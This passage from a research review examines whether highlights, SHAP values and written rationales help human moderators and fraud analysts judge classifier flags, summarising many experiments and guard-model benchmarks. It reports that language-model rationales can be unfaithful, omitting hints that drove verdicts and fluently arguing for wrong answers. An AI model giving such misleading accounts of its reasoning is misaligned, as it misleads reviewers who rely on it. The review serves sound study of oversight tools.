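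Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, though the differences between types of explanation were not significant. Compared with no AI support, a verdict with an explanation had an effect of 0.52, so Haag attributes most of the benefit to the verdict. The averages also combine cases where the verdict was right with cases where it was wrong. If a classifier is more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation that only makes them accept more of the classifier's verdicts will raise their accuracy.

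### Missed abuse and false alarms

Highlights can change the kinds of mistakes people make without changing how many they make. In the Wikipedia experiment, showing full highlights without a verdict raised the rate of missed toxicity from 0.276 to 0.353 and lowered the false alarm rate from 0.179 to 0.133. Both changes were statistically significant. With 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments, people would miss 77 more toxic comments and raise 46 fewer false alarms.

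Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the highlighted words and paid less attention to the rest, which sometimes contained the toxic part. When participants also saw the verdict, adding full highlights moved both rates in the same directions, but the changes were smaller and not significant.

Participants also seem to have treated the absence of highlights as evidence that a comment was harmless. With highlighting turned on, they agreed more often with "not toxic" verdicts, which usually came with no marked words, and less often with "toxic" verdicts. The drop in agreement with "toxic" verdicts is more relevant to reviewers who see only flagged posts, since those posts rarely lack highlights. It could help clear innocent posts, but it could also let more abuse through.

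Whether that trade is acceptable depends on the policy. It may suit a forum that removes too many harmless arguments, but it would be dangerous in a queue of possible threats. An operator that tests highlights should measure both kinds of error, since overall accuracy can stay the same while one gets much worse.

### Overreliance and confidence

In the Wikipedia experiment, the classifier's verdict influenced people much more than the highlights did. Seeing the verdict raised agreement with the classifier from 0.432 to 0.535, which made participants more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding full highlights left agreement almost unchanged at 0.533 and did not help participants recognise wrong verdicts.

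Yao's results for SHAP values are similar. When the advice was wrong, participants' final answers matched it in 85 of 140 cases with the verdict alone and in 86 of 140 with all the SHAP values at once. In about a third of the cases with wrong advice in these two conditions, participants switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Because the sample was small, the statistical model does not rule out a moderate effect of SHAP in either direction.

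When the SHAP values were revealed in steps, people switched to the wrong answer in 22 percent of cases instead of 33 percent. The difference could be due to chance. It might also have come from the extra time people spent on the advice as they clicked through the steps.

Explanations look better when judged by participants' confidence than by their accuracy. Confidence rose by 8.1 points when participants saw all the SHAP values at once and by 5.1 when they saw only the verdict, although final accuracy was no higher. In moderation, a reviewer who feels surer of a decision is probably less likely to ask a colleague or look up the context. A developer who evaluates highlights by asking reviewers how confident they feel could easily mistake this added confidence for an improvement.

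Other recent experiments also found that explanations did not make people more selective about when to rely on an AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that neither feature-based nor example-based explanations, alone or together, had a positive effect on any form of reliance compared with advice alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

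### Time and distress

The clearest benefit of highlights in the Wikipedia experiment was speed. Participants took 10.16 seconds per comment when they saw only the comment, 11.87 seconds when they also saw the verdict, and 9.95 seconds when full highlights were added. Adding highlights to the verdict would therefore save about half an hour per 1,000 comments, mainly by removing a delay that the verdict had caused. That delay presumably arose because people had to reconcile the verdict with their own opinion.

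Explanations took extra time in the other two experiments. Yao's participants spent a median of 4.0 seconds looking at the advice when it included all the SHAP values, compared with 2.6 seconds for the verdict alone. Both kinds of explanation increased the time people took in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

The layout may explain the difference. The Wikipedia experiment put the highlights on the comment itself, so they could guide a person's first reading. Yao's participants had already read the item and given an answer, and Nguyen and colleagues placed the explanation below the tweet, which added to the reading. Carton and colleagues note that asking for a decision before showing any advice might reduce the influence of the verdict, but would limit the time saved. Calabrese and colleagues also used speed as their outcome measure, in a study of professional moderators.

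Nguyen and colleagues also measured how the work affected participants, who rated six negative feelings, including sadness, fear and anger, on five-point scales before and after the task. The total rose by 1.7 points with saliency maps and by 3.4 without an explanation. The researchers suggest that people with a saliency map could look at a few marked words without taking in the hateful meaning of the whole sentence.

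If they are right, reading less of a post may protect moderators from distress but could also lead them to miss abuse outside the highlighted words. The study doesn't show whether the participants who felt better also read less.

With counterfactuals, negative feelings rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants, whom the tweets targeted, and by 1.7 among the others. Asian participants were also faster, taking 257 seconds for the 12 tweets compared with 349. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could save money by giving such posts to moderators from the targeted group, who would then bear more of the distress. The groups' distress did not differ significantly with saliency maps or without explanations.

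Counterfactuals also seemed to strengthen stereotypes. Participants rated their agreement with three statements at the start and end, all of which the researchers considered implicitly anti-Asian. Agreement rose more with counterfactuals than without an explanation. But one statement was that the Chinese Communist Party spies on innocent Chinese people, which someone could believe without being prejudiced against Asians. The score also counted only increases in agreement, so random changes between the two ratings would raise it.

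These findings need to be replicated. The study compared many outcomes across conditions and groups, and most of its significant results have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so some may be due to chance.

### Hints about what a verdict missed

An attribution describes what led to a verdict, but a reviewer may need information that the verdict doesn't reflect. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to find such information. They define the value of information as how much adding it to the verdict raises the accuracy of the best possible decision, so information the verdict already reflects has no value.

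A preregistered experiment, with an analysis plan published beforehand, tested the hints on 232 participants. They read conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the final reply was toxic. Everyone also saw a verdict from a group of human annotators rather than a classifier. The annotators in this group were millennial Asian women with a college degree. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of all annotators, including those outside the group.

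Each participant judged seven conversations in each of four conditions:

| Help in addition to the first verdict | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Features of the text, chosen without regard to the verdict | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Hints about what the verdict missed | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |
| A second verdict, from an AI model | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |

A hint named a pattern, such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative", quoted a short excerpt and explained the pattern in a sentence. The 11-point gain is far larger than any in the experiments with highlights. The AI model's verdict didn't help, although in theory it gave participants at least as much information about the right answer as the hints did. People apparently made better use of that information when they could check it against the text.

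The low accuracy in the other conditions is puzzling, since random guessing would get 50 percent. Across the test data, the annotators' verdict matched the majority 84.7 percent of the time. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, copying the verdict would have been more accurate than participants were in any of the four conditions. Either participants often rejected correct verdicts or the conversations were unusually difficult. In both cases, the hints might help less when reviewers are already accurate.

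The experiment also had no group that saw attributions, so it doesn't directly compare hints with highlights. But it suggests why highlights add so little. For the Python prompt, a hint of this kind could be that the user wants to stop a program. The reviewer could confirm this by reading the prompt and would then have a reason to dismiss the flag. A highlight on "kill" only marks a word the reviewer would probably have noticed anyway.

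### Practice and feedback

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, the combination did significantly worse on average, according to MIT Sloan, where the three researchers work. The Wikipedia experiment fits this pattern, since people with the verdict and full highlights scored 0.524 and people alone scored 0.544.

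In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same experiments and argue that most of them gave people little chance to learn. Participants in a typical experiment worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were never told which answers were right.

When people had explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, though the interval for this estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 24 results come from experiments with both, and no experiment varied only the feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference.

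If feedback does matter, short experiments may underestimate what a moderator could learn from highlights. After thousands of flags from one classifier, a moderator might notice that "kill" near a programming term usually means a false alarm. But Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning, and moderators often learn of their mistakes only through appeals. They also learn more about false alarms than about missed abuse this way, because the author of a harmful post that stays up has no reason to appeal. An operator could address both problems by mixing posts with settled decisions into the queue and showing moderators the right answer immediately after each one.

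## Studies with professional reviewers

Professional moderators differ from crowd workers in ways that could make highlights more or less useful. They already know the policy, so they have less to learn from an explanation, but they can also more easily notice when it is wrong. They decide in seconds, and reading anything extra slows them down. Most items reach their queue because a person or an automated system flagged them.

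*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice too readily. Nine studies found it and four did not. Five of the nine had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the studies in which experts did a task from their own job, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. The survey suggests that crowd workers have little incentive to check advice. But most of the studies that found the bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

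Professional moderators also apply a different standard from lay users. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared how registered users and paid moderators judged ten real comments from AOL's comment sections, two each for violence, doxxing, hate speech, sexual content and personal attacks. The 863 users chose to leave a comment up in 66 percent of their decisions, while the moderators approved half of the comments. The two groups agreed 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. Ten comments are too few for a general estimate, and neither group saw explanations. But scoring moderators against lay people's labels could count a correct application of the policy as a mistake.

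### Tagged posts at Snapchat

Calabrese and colleagues asked 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires, to judge 2,400 English posts each. The moderators saw 800 posts on their own, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged words. The researchers varied the order of these three settings and used each block of posts equally often in each. They instructed the moderators to judge the post rather than the explanation, and told them that the system was recording their times.

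| Explanation | Change in time per post | Moderators who got faster | Moderators who got slower | Moderators who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | +0.02 s | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| Tagged words | −1.34 s | 36% | 12% | 84% |

The tags saved the moderators 7.4 percent of the roughly 18 seconds they spent on each post, or about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts. The policy rule saved no time, probably because the moderators already knew it. Only 8 percent said they consistently took the rule into account, compared with 60 percent for the tags.

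All three moderators who were slower with the tags had worked with them in the first setting. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual ones, so moderators may have needed time to adjust. That adjustment can't explain the average time saved, because each setting came first about equally often. But the published standard error of 0.32 seconds understates the uncertainty in that average, because the statistical model allowed for differences in moderators' speeds but not in their responses to the tags, which clearly varied.

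Neither explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy. When they saw only the post, accuracy ranged from 73 to 92 percent across moderators. The researchers measured accuracy against crowdsourced labels that they had partly revised to fit platform policies, so some of the moderators' "errors" may have been disagreements with the annotators.

The researchers used tags made by people, most of them correct, because they wanted to know what good explanations could do and the best available model for producing such tags had an F1 of only 53 percent. The tags also linked the marked words to policy terms, which Shapley highlights don't do. The experiment didn't test plain highlights, so we can't tell how much of the time saved came from marking words and how much from naming the policy terms. Plain highlights did save crowd workers time in Carton and colleagues' experiment, but those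 workers were new to the task.

The moderators said that slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context usually make them unsure. Participants in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), a study of trust-and-safety work, also cautioned that AI models used in moderation need to understand cultural context and coded language. An attribution can draw a moderator's attention to an unfamiliar word but doesn't provide its meaning.

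### What the wrong explanations tested

In each setting, 640 of the 800 posts broke the policy and had a correct explanation, 80 broke it but had a wrong explanation, and 80 did not break it but had an explanation of why they supposedly did.

In one post that broke the policy, the author plans to travel with "my trans boyfriend" and calls Muslim countries full of terrorists. The correct tags mark "muslim" as the protected characteristic, while the wrong ones mark the boyfriend as the target. A moderator who trusted the wrong tags would still have reached the right decision. Researchers can use posts like this to test whether wrong tags confuse or slow moderators, but not whether they lead moderators to accept a false flag.

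The 80 harmless posts do test that. One reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up", and its last two words reject the insult. The researchers removed the tag from those words but left "women" marked as the target and "are scum" as a dehumanising comparison. A display that marks "kill" in the Python prompt but not "process" hides the harmless context in the same way.

Calabrese and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy on these 80 posts either. This encouraging result suggests that moderators are not easily misled by an occasional wrong explanation. But a real queue of uncertain and disputed cases probably contains more than 10 percent false flags. If explanations were wrong as often as the best model's are, moderators might check every tag and lose the time saved, or stop looking at the tags. Moderators in this experiment already complained about inaccurate tags.

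The experiment also can't measure the effect of the flag itself, because moderators in all three settings saw on screen that someone had reported the post as potentially harmful.

### Highlights from a language model at Google

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) reports a large gain in accuracy in a pilot at Google. A language model highlighted relevant passages for the company's human raters. Their precision (the share of their violation judgments that were correct) and recall (the share of violations they found) both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

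The language model produces these highlights by reading the text against the policy and marking passages that might break it. They therefore give the rater a second opinion on the content, much as the guard model LEG does, rather than an attribution of the classifier's score. Raters can also infer from a highlight that the model found a possible violation. In separate tests on 50,000 comments, Google's best model agreed with human verdicts at least 90 percent of the time on each of four policies. Raters could therefore have improved partly by following the model more often, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of help risks biasing raters towards agreement. The result shows that help can make professionals more accurate, but not that an explanation of the classifier's score would do so.

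### Fraud analysts with SHAP and LIME

Two experiments tested SHAP and LIME with professional fraud analysts who review flagged online purchases. As in moderation, the system decides clear cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to people. The analysts saw details such as addresses, the device and the card's history. The explanations listed the six features that contributed most to the fraud score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

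Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three analysts judge 200 transactions without the model's score, 200 with it, and 300 with each of three explanation methods. Half of the transactions were fraudulent. One of these methods, TreeInterpreter, is made for models built from decision trees, like the one in the study.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They used 500 new transactions per condition, kept the real fraud rate of 15 percent and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of the internet address.

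Their main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, with missed fraud counting more heavily than a blocked purchase.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
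| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, analysts were almost nine points more accurate with SHAP than with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 15 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain from explanations in that experiment as significant, contrary to the 2021 report. The two experiments disagree less than Amarasinghe and colleagues imply, since neither found reliable evidence that explanations improve accuracy.

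In 2022, analysts took 16 seconds longer with SHAP than with the score alone, and SHAP did not reduce the revenue lost. About six of those seconds come from a ten-minute penalty the researchers added for every case passed to a senior colleague. SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, so some of the remaining delay may have come from getting used to it.

Random features, shown as placebo explanations, did about as well as SHAP. The analysts were less confident with the placebo explanations than with the real ones, but their decisions did not measurably change. They said they were sure of their decision in 36 percent of cases with LIME and 24 percent with the score alone, but they performed no better with LIME. Yao's lay participants also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

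The analysts caught less fraud with SHAP than with the score alone, much as crowd workers who saw highlights missed more toxicity. This is weak evidence, though. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, and the difference of about eight cases is not significant. The analysts also completed the conditions in sequence and tended to approve more transactions over time. They caught the least fraud with the irrelevant facts, which was one of the last two conditions.

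In interviews, one analyst reported ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another checked them carefully. The analysts wanted explanations that were easy to verify against the rest of the data, and a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been.

These results may not carry over to text. A fraud analyst has to read a separate list and find the matching details on a long page, but highlights mark words the moderator is already reading, so they might cause less delay. The three analysts were the company's entire staff for this work, but three people are too few to represent fraud analysts in general, let alone moderators.

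### Trained and untrained people on the same task

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 Prolific workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Both groups saw the same texts, which avoids a problem with comparing professionals and crowd workers across separate experiments, where both the people and the task differ. GPT-4 supplied a verdict and, in some conditions, highlighted the parts it identified as meeting the standard. The researchers chose the texts so that GPT-4's verdict was right 80 percent of the time.

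| | Tutors, verdict only | Tutors, with highlights | Prolific workers, verdict only | Prolific workers, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 70.7% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Followed a wrong verdict | 66.0% | 65.4% | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Rejected a right verdict | 20.6% | 20.2% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| Seconds per text | 5.9 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 12.6 |

The tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts but also rejected more right ones. Because most of the verdicts were right, this scepticism lowered their accuracy. Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance, but they almost doubled the time spent on each text.

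Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the Prolific workers. Their average age was 22, and everyone completed the same short training before starting. The results may therefore reflect confidence in one's own judgment more than expertise. Experienced moderators might be better at rejecting the AI's wrong verdicts while accepting its correct ones.

SHAP produced a similar result with lay people who saw only flagged cases. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), 102 students judged whether a classifier had correctly identified people with high incomes. Their accuracy was 61 percent with SHAP and 59 percent without it. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence that SHAP made little difference than a non-significant result alone would be.

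Professionals and lay people therefore differ most clearly in how readily they follow the AI. Neither group became reliably more accurate with SHAP, and the effect on speed varied more with the design of the explanation than with the people using it.

### How large a test of accuracy would have to be

Samples of professionals are often very small. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 12 security analysts and 12 students each judged four alerts with each of four types of explanation. The analysts therefore made 48 decisions per type, enough to detect only a very large difference in accuracy.

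For moderation, the most important number is how many false flags each person reviews, because these are the cases in which a highlight could expose the classifier's mistake or help to hide it. Suppose every moderator works both with and without highlights. The number of moderators needed is roughly

$$J \approx \frac{7.85}{d^2}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{m}\right)$$

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the accuracy on false flags without and with highlights, *d* is the difference between them, *m* is the number of false flags each moderator reviews in each condition, and τ is the standard deviation of the effect across moderators. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

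If moderators correctly dismiss 80 percent of false flags without highlights, and τ is five percentage points, the approximate numbers are:

| Improvement to detect | Moderators needed, 20 false flags each | Moderators needed, 80 false flags each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 55 | 20 |
| 2 points | 350 | 125 |
| 1 point | 1,400 | 500 |

On these assumptions, an experiment the size of the one at Snapchat could detect a change of about five points on false flags. Detecting the one-point effect that Haag's review of lay experiments suggests would take more moderators than most companies could spare. An equivalence test is more practical because an operator could decide in advance that a gain of less than five points isn't worth the cost of the software.

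If 10 percent of flags are false, a moderator has to review 800 flagged posts per condition to see 80 false ones. Making half the flags false would reduce this to 160, but it could also change moderators' behavior by teaching them to distrust the classifier. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. In the fraud experiments, someone who approved every transaction would have been right 85 percent of the time at the real fraud rate, more often than the analysts in any condition. A moderation experiment should therefore keep roughly the real share of false flags and report results for correct and false flags separately.

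It should also include a placebo condition with random words highlighted, as the second fraud experiment did. Senior moderators who apply the same policy should decide the correct answers without seeing the highlights. Researchers could also score the reasons moderators give, because someone can reach the right decision while citing the wrong rule. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) does this for people reporting illegal content, checking which legal provision they choose and rating their written reasons on four dimensions.

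## Written rationales as an alternative

A guard model built on a language model can generate a written rationale that names the rule and describes the context, whereas a highlight can only mark words in the text. For the Python prompt, the rationale might be that the violence rule does not apply because "kill" here means stopping a program. But a language model generates a rationale the same way it generates any other text, one likely word at a time, and nothing in this process guarantees that the rationale describes what determined the verdict.

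### Reasons before and after the verdict

Some guards write their reasons before giving a verdict. The model reads those reasons before deciding, so they can influence the verdict, but other things can too. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents, cites two results on this kind of written reasoning. Turpin and others showed that it can be systematically unfaithful, and Chen and others found that models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20 percent of cases. The equivalent in moderation would be a guard that flags a post because of a swearword but writes only about the author's intentions.

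Writing out reasons for every prompt is also slow. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, a guard that writes reasons only on request. It learns from a slower guard that writes the strongest harmless reading of a prompt, then the strongest harmful reading, then a comparison of the two. LR-GUARD compresses these three steps into 32 internal slots instead of writing them out. When processing one prompt at a time, it is 19 times faster than the slower guard and about as good at detecting unsafe prompts (F1 of 88.0 versus 87.2 on AEGIS2.0).

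When a reviewer asks for reasons, a second component turns the slots into sentences. These sentences can't have influenced the verdict, because the guard has already given it. They have some connection to the verdict, since training adjusts the same internal states for both. However, the second component learns to reproduce what the slower guard wrote, and Islam and colleagues judge its output by its similarity to that text. A close match shows that LR-GUARD can reproduce another model's argument about the prompt, but LR-GUARD may have reached its own verdict differently. A more direct test would be to alter the slots and check whether the verdict and the sentences change together.

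### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on the reasoning and answers that four language models produced in response. Three other language models labelled each text as safe or unsafe and copied the words that supported the label. People took over when none of the copied passages matched the text exactly.

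Only three families of guards output explanations for their verdicts. The table shows their F1 scores, in percent, for classifying the prompts and for the overlap between their evidence and the reference evidence.

| Guard | Verdict on the prompt | Evidence in the prompt | Evidence in the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus, 14B | 82.6 | 9.5 | 14.6 |
| GPTSafeGuard, 20B | 87.0 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
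| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | 88.2 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.3 | 11.7 | 14.9 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that guards struggle to find the evidence for their verdicts. But the measure counts words shared with the reference evidence, so a guard scores lower if it explains something in its own words. In one prompt, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. If the reference evidence is "hide mace from airport security", a guard might write, "The user wants to get a weapon past airport security, which would break the rule on dangerous items." This explanation is correct but shares only two words with the reference. It would score 17 percent, which is still higher than any guard's score in the table. The average also includes safe texts, where it is unclear what the evidence should be.

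PolyGuard-8B gave the best verdicts on prompts, with an F1 of 91.2, but scored only 16.6 for naming the risk category. The best category score was GPTSafeGuard's 62.3. Some of these errors may come from differences between a guard's own categories and the benchmark's. Even so, a reviewer can't assume that a guard with reliable verdicts also names the right rule.

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the reasons themselves, because its datasets record what kind of harm each meme does. Models that read both images and text described each meme, explained whether it was harmful and gave a verdict. A language model then read only the explanation and compared the harm it described with the dataset's annotation. This comparison excluded explanations that got the image wrong. The table shows how often the explanation gave the wrong kind of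 harm when a verdict of harmful was correct.

| Memes | What the explanation had to get right | Qwen3-8B-VL | Qwen3-32B-VL | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Type of target | 14.3% | 21.6% | 20.5% |
| US politics | Type of target | 27.1% | 19.6% | 35.6% |
| Misogyny | Type of misogyny | 16.1% | 8.5% | 18.3% |
| LGBTQ+ Pride | Stance | 45.1% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Some of these errors, such as confusing an attack on a community with an attack on society, may matter little. Others would put a false reason in the statement a platform sends to the user. Improving a model's verdicts didn't reliably improve its reasons. On the Pride memes, a method called Thyme raised a smaller model's accuracy from 60.2 to 74.6 percent, but the model's overall score for identifying the harm fell from 72.7 to 65.3.

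Explanations of false flags are the most dangerous for a reviewer. The judging model was told to object only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful reading. It objected to Qwen3-8B-VL's explanations in 10 to 11 percent of cases, so most false flags presumably came with a reason that some reviewers would accept.

The models also described things that were not in the image. One mistook a bottle of bleach for cough drops, so it passed a meme that presented bleach as medicine. Wang, Zhao and colleagues reduced such errors by training a model with rewards for accurate descriptions. The share of visual facts that the image supported rose from 73–81 percent to 94–98 percent, depending on the dataset. This overstates the improvement somewhat, because the training rewarded the same score that the test measured. The score for identifying the harm rose by ten points on the misogyny memes but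 by only 0.2 points on the political ones.

### Evidence spread over a conversation

In a long conversation, every message can look harmless on its own. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, built a dataset of 4,167 mostly synthetic conversations to study which messages lead a chatbot to give unsafe help. To test a message or passage, they replaced it with neutral text, kept the user's other messages the same and let the chatbot answer again. They counted the original text as strong evidence if the replacement lowered the unsafe score by at least 0.40.

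They used these results to train MTAG-Probe, a model that marks the important messages and words. They also asked two language models, the chatbot that had given the unsafe answer and a separate safety judge, to name the evidence.

| Source of the evidence | F1 for finding the messages | Named evidence where there was none |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 63.6% | 28.7% |
| The chatbot itself | 35.6% | 99.3% |
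| The safety judge | 39.5% | 94.7% |

The first column gives MTAG-Probe an advantage because it learned from labels of the same kind. The second column shows that a language model asked for evidence nearly always names some, so a reviewer can infer almost nothing about whether a flag is right from the presence of quoted evidence in a written rationale. MTAG-Probe also marked evidence in 42 percent of 587 harmless conversations about sensitive subjects.

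To test whether the marked words affected other guards' verdicts, Subramanian and colleagues took conversations that Llama Guard or ShieldGemma had flagged in another collection. They deleted 15 percent of the user's words and ran the same guard again.

| Words deleted | Llama Guard flags cleared | ShieldGemma flags cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked by MTAG-Probe | 50.6% | 28.7% |
| Random words | 17.7% | 15.2% |
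| Words from a list of risky terms | 7.2% | 7.0% |

This test also deleted random words, which the test of LEG's trained highlights did not, so it shows that the marked words mattered more than others. But about half of Llama Guard's flags and 71 percent of ShieldGemma's remained after the marked words were deleted. In those conversations, a reviewer would have seen marked words that were not necessary for the flag. Deleting risky terms had even less effect than deleting random words, which suggests that alarming vocabulary played only a small part in these flags.

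Choosing the right message mattered more than choosing the right words within it. Deleting the highest-ranked words reversed 48.4 percent of MTAG-Probe's own verdicts, and deleting random words from the messages it had chosen reversed 44.0 percent. For a long conversation, it may therefore be enough to direct the reviewer to two or three messages to read in full.

### How written reasons change people's decisions

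In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested short written explanations on 454 crowd workers. Each explanation named the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied, or gave the reason the post was harmless. GPT-3.5 wrote one set of explanations and two of the researchers wrote another. Each worker judged the same 30 posts, choosing one of four levels of action for each, from allowing the post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic.

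| What participants saw | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Machine-written explanation | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Expert-written explanation | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

People's accuracy on subtly toxic posts rose by 2.4 percentage points with machine-written explanations and by 7.2 points with expert-written ones. The machine-written explanations did not improve overall accuracy, because people did slightly worse on harmless posts that looked toxic, which reviewers of flagged posts see often. Both sets of explanations also added about four seconds to the median time of 10.6 seconds per post.

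The difference between the two sets came largely from wrong explanations. GPT-3.5 was right about only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. The machine-written explanation described this as a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the participants who saw this explanation, 39.8 percent judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw none.

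The experts' explanations were always correct, so part of their benefit may have come from revealing the answer. No participants saw only a correct verdict, but some saw just the name of the targeted group, or "N/A" for harmless posts. These labels also reveal much of the answer, yet overall accuracy with them was 61.7 percent, no better than with the post alone. That is some evidence that the explanation itself helps. With only ten posts of each kind, though, the results could depend heavily on which posts were chosen. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was already right about eight of the ten subtly toxic posts, and current models would probably do better.

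Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether machine-written reasons can persuade people of a wrong answer in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They had GPT-3 explain both why each of 100 tweets from HateXplain was hateful and why it was not. One tweet told somebody to ban the Nazis before worrying about the author's tweets. GPT-3's explanation for calling this hateful was that the tweet downplayed the severity of Nazi ideology.

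The researchers recruited 2,400 people through two crowdsourcing sites, with different people in each round. Three people rated each combination of tweet and explanation from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

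Rationales that argued for the wrong answer moved the average rating by 0.48 points on harmless tweets and 0.39 points on hateful ones, both statistically significant changes. GPT-3 produced rationales for either side equally readily, so a fluent rationale is weak evidence that a flag is correct.

Wang, Hee and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of the tweets. This figure is less reliable because it counts tweets whose majority label differed from the one given by three other people who had seen no explanation. The original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so three new people would have changed some labels even without explanations. The study did not run a second round without explanations to measure how many.

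Showing both explanations barely changed the average ratings. When GPT-3 wrote the explanations step by step, people also misclassified fewer tweets than with a single explanation. But those pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated them did not scroll to the end. Reading 173 words takes about 40 seconds, more than twice as long as Snapchat's moderators spent on a whole post.

More recent evidence also supports showing people arguments for and against several options. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, people in Germany reported illegal posts and chose the legal provision that each post violated. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a reason, and another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI favoured the wrong provision, 46 percent of the first group and 74 percent of the second chose the right one. When it favoured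 the right provision, the figures were 87 and 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The median time was 204 seconds in the first group and 236 seconds in the second.

The interface had also preselected the suggested provision for the first group, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the written reason. The participants were lay people, and professional moderators might have been harder to mislead. Still, a guard such as LR-GUARD could give reviewers both the harmless and the harmful reading with little extra work, since it can write them out separately.

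### Three kinds of reason compared

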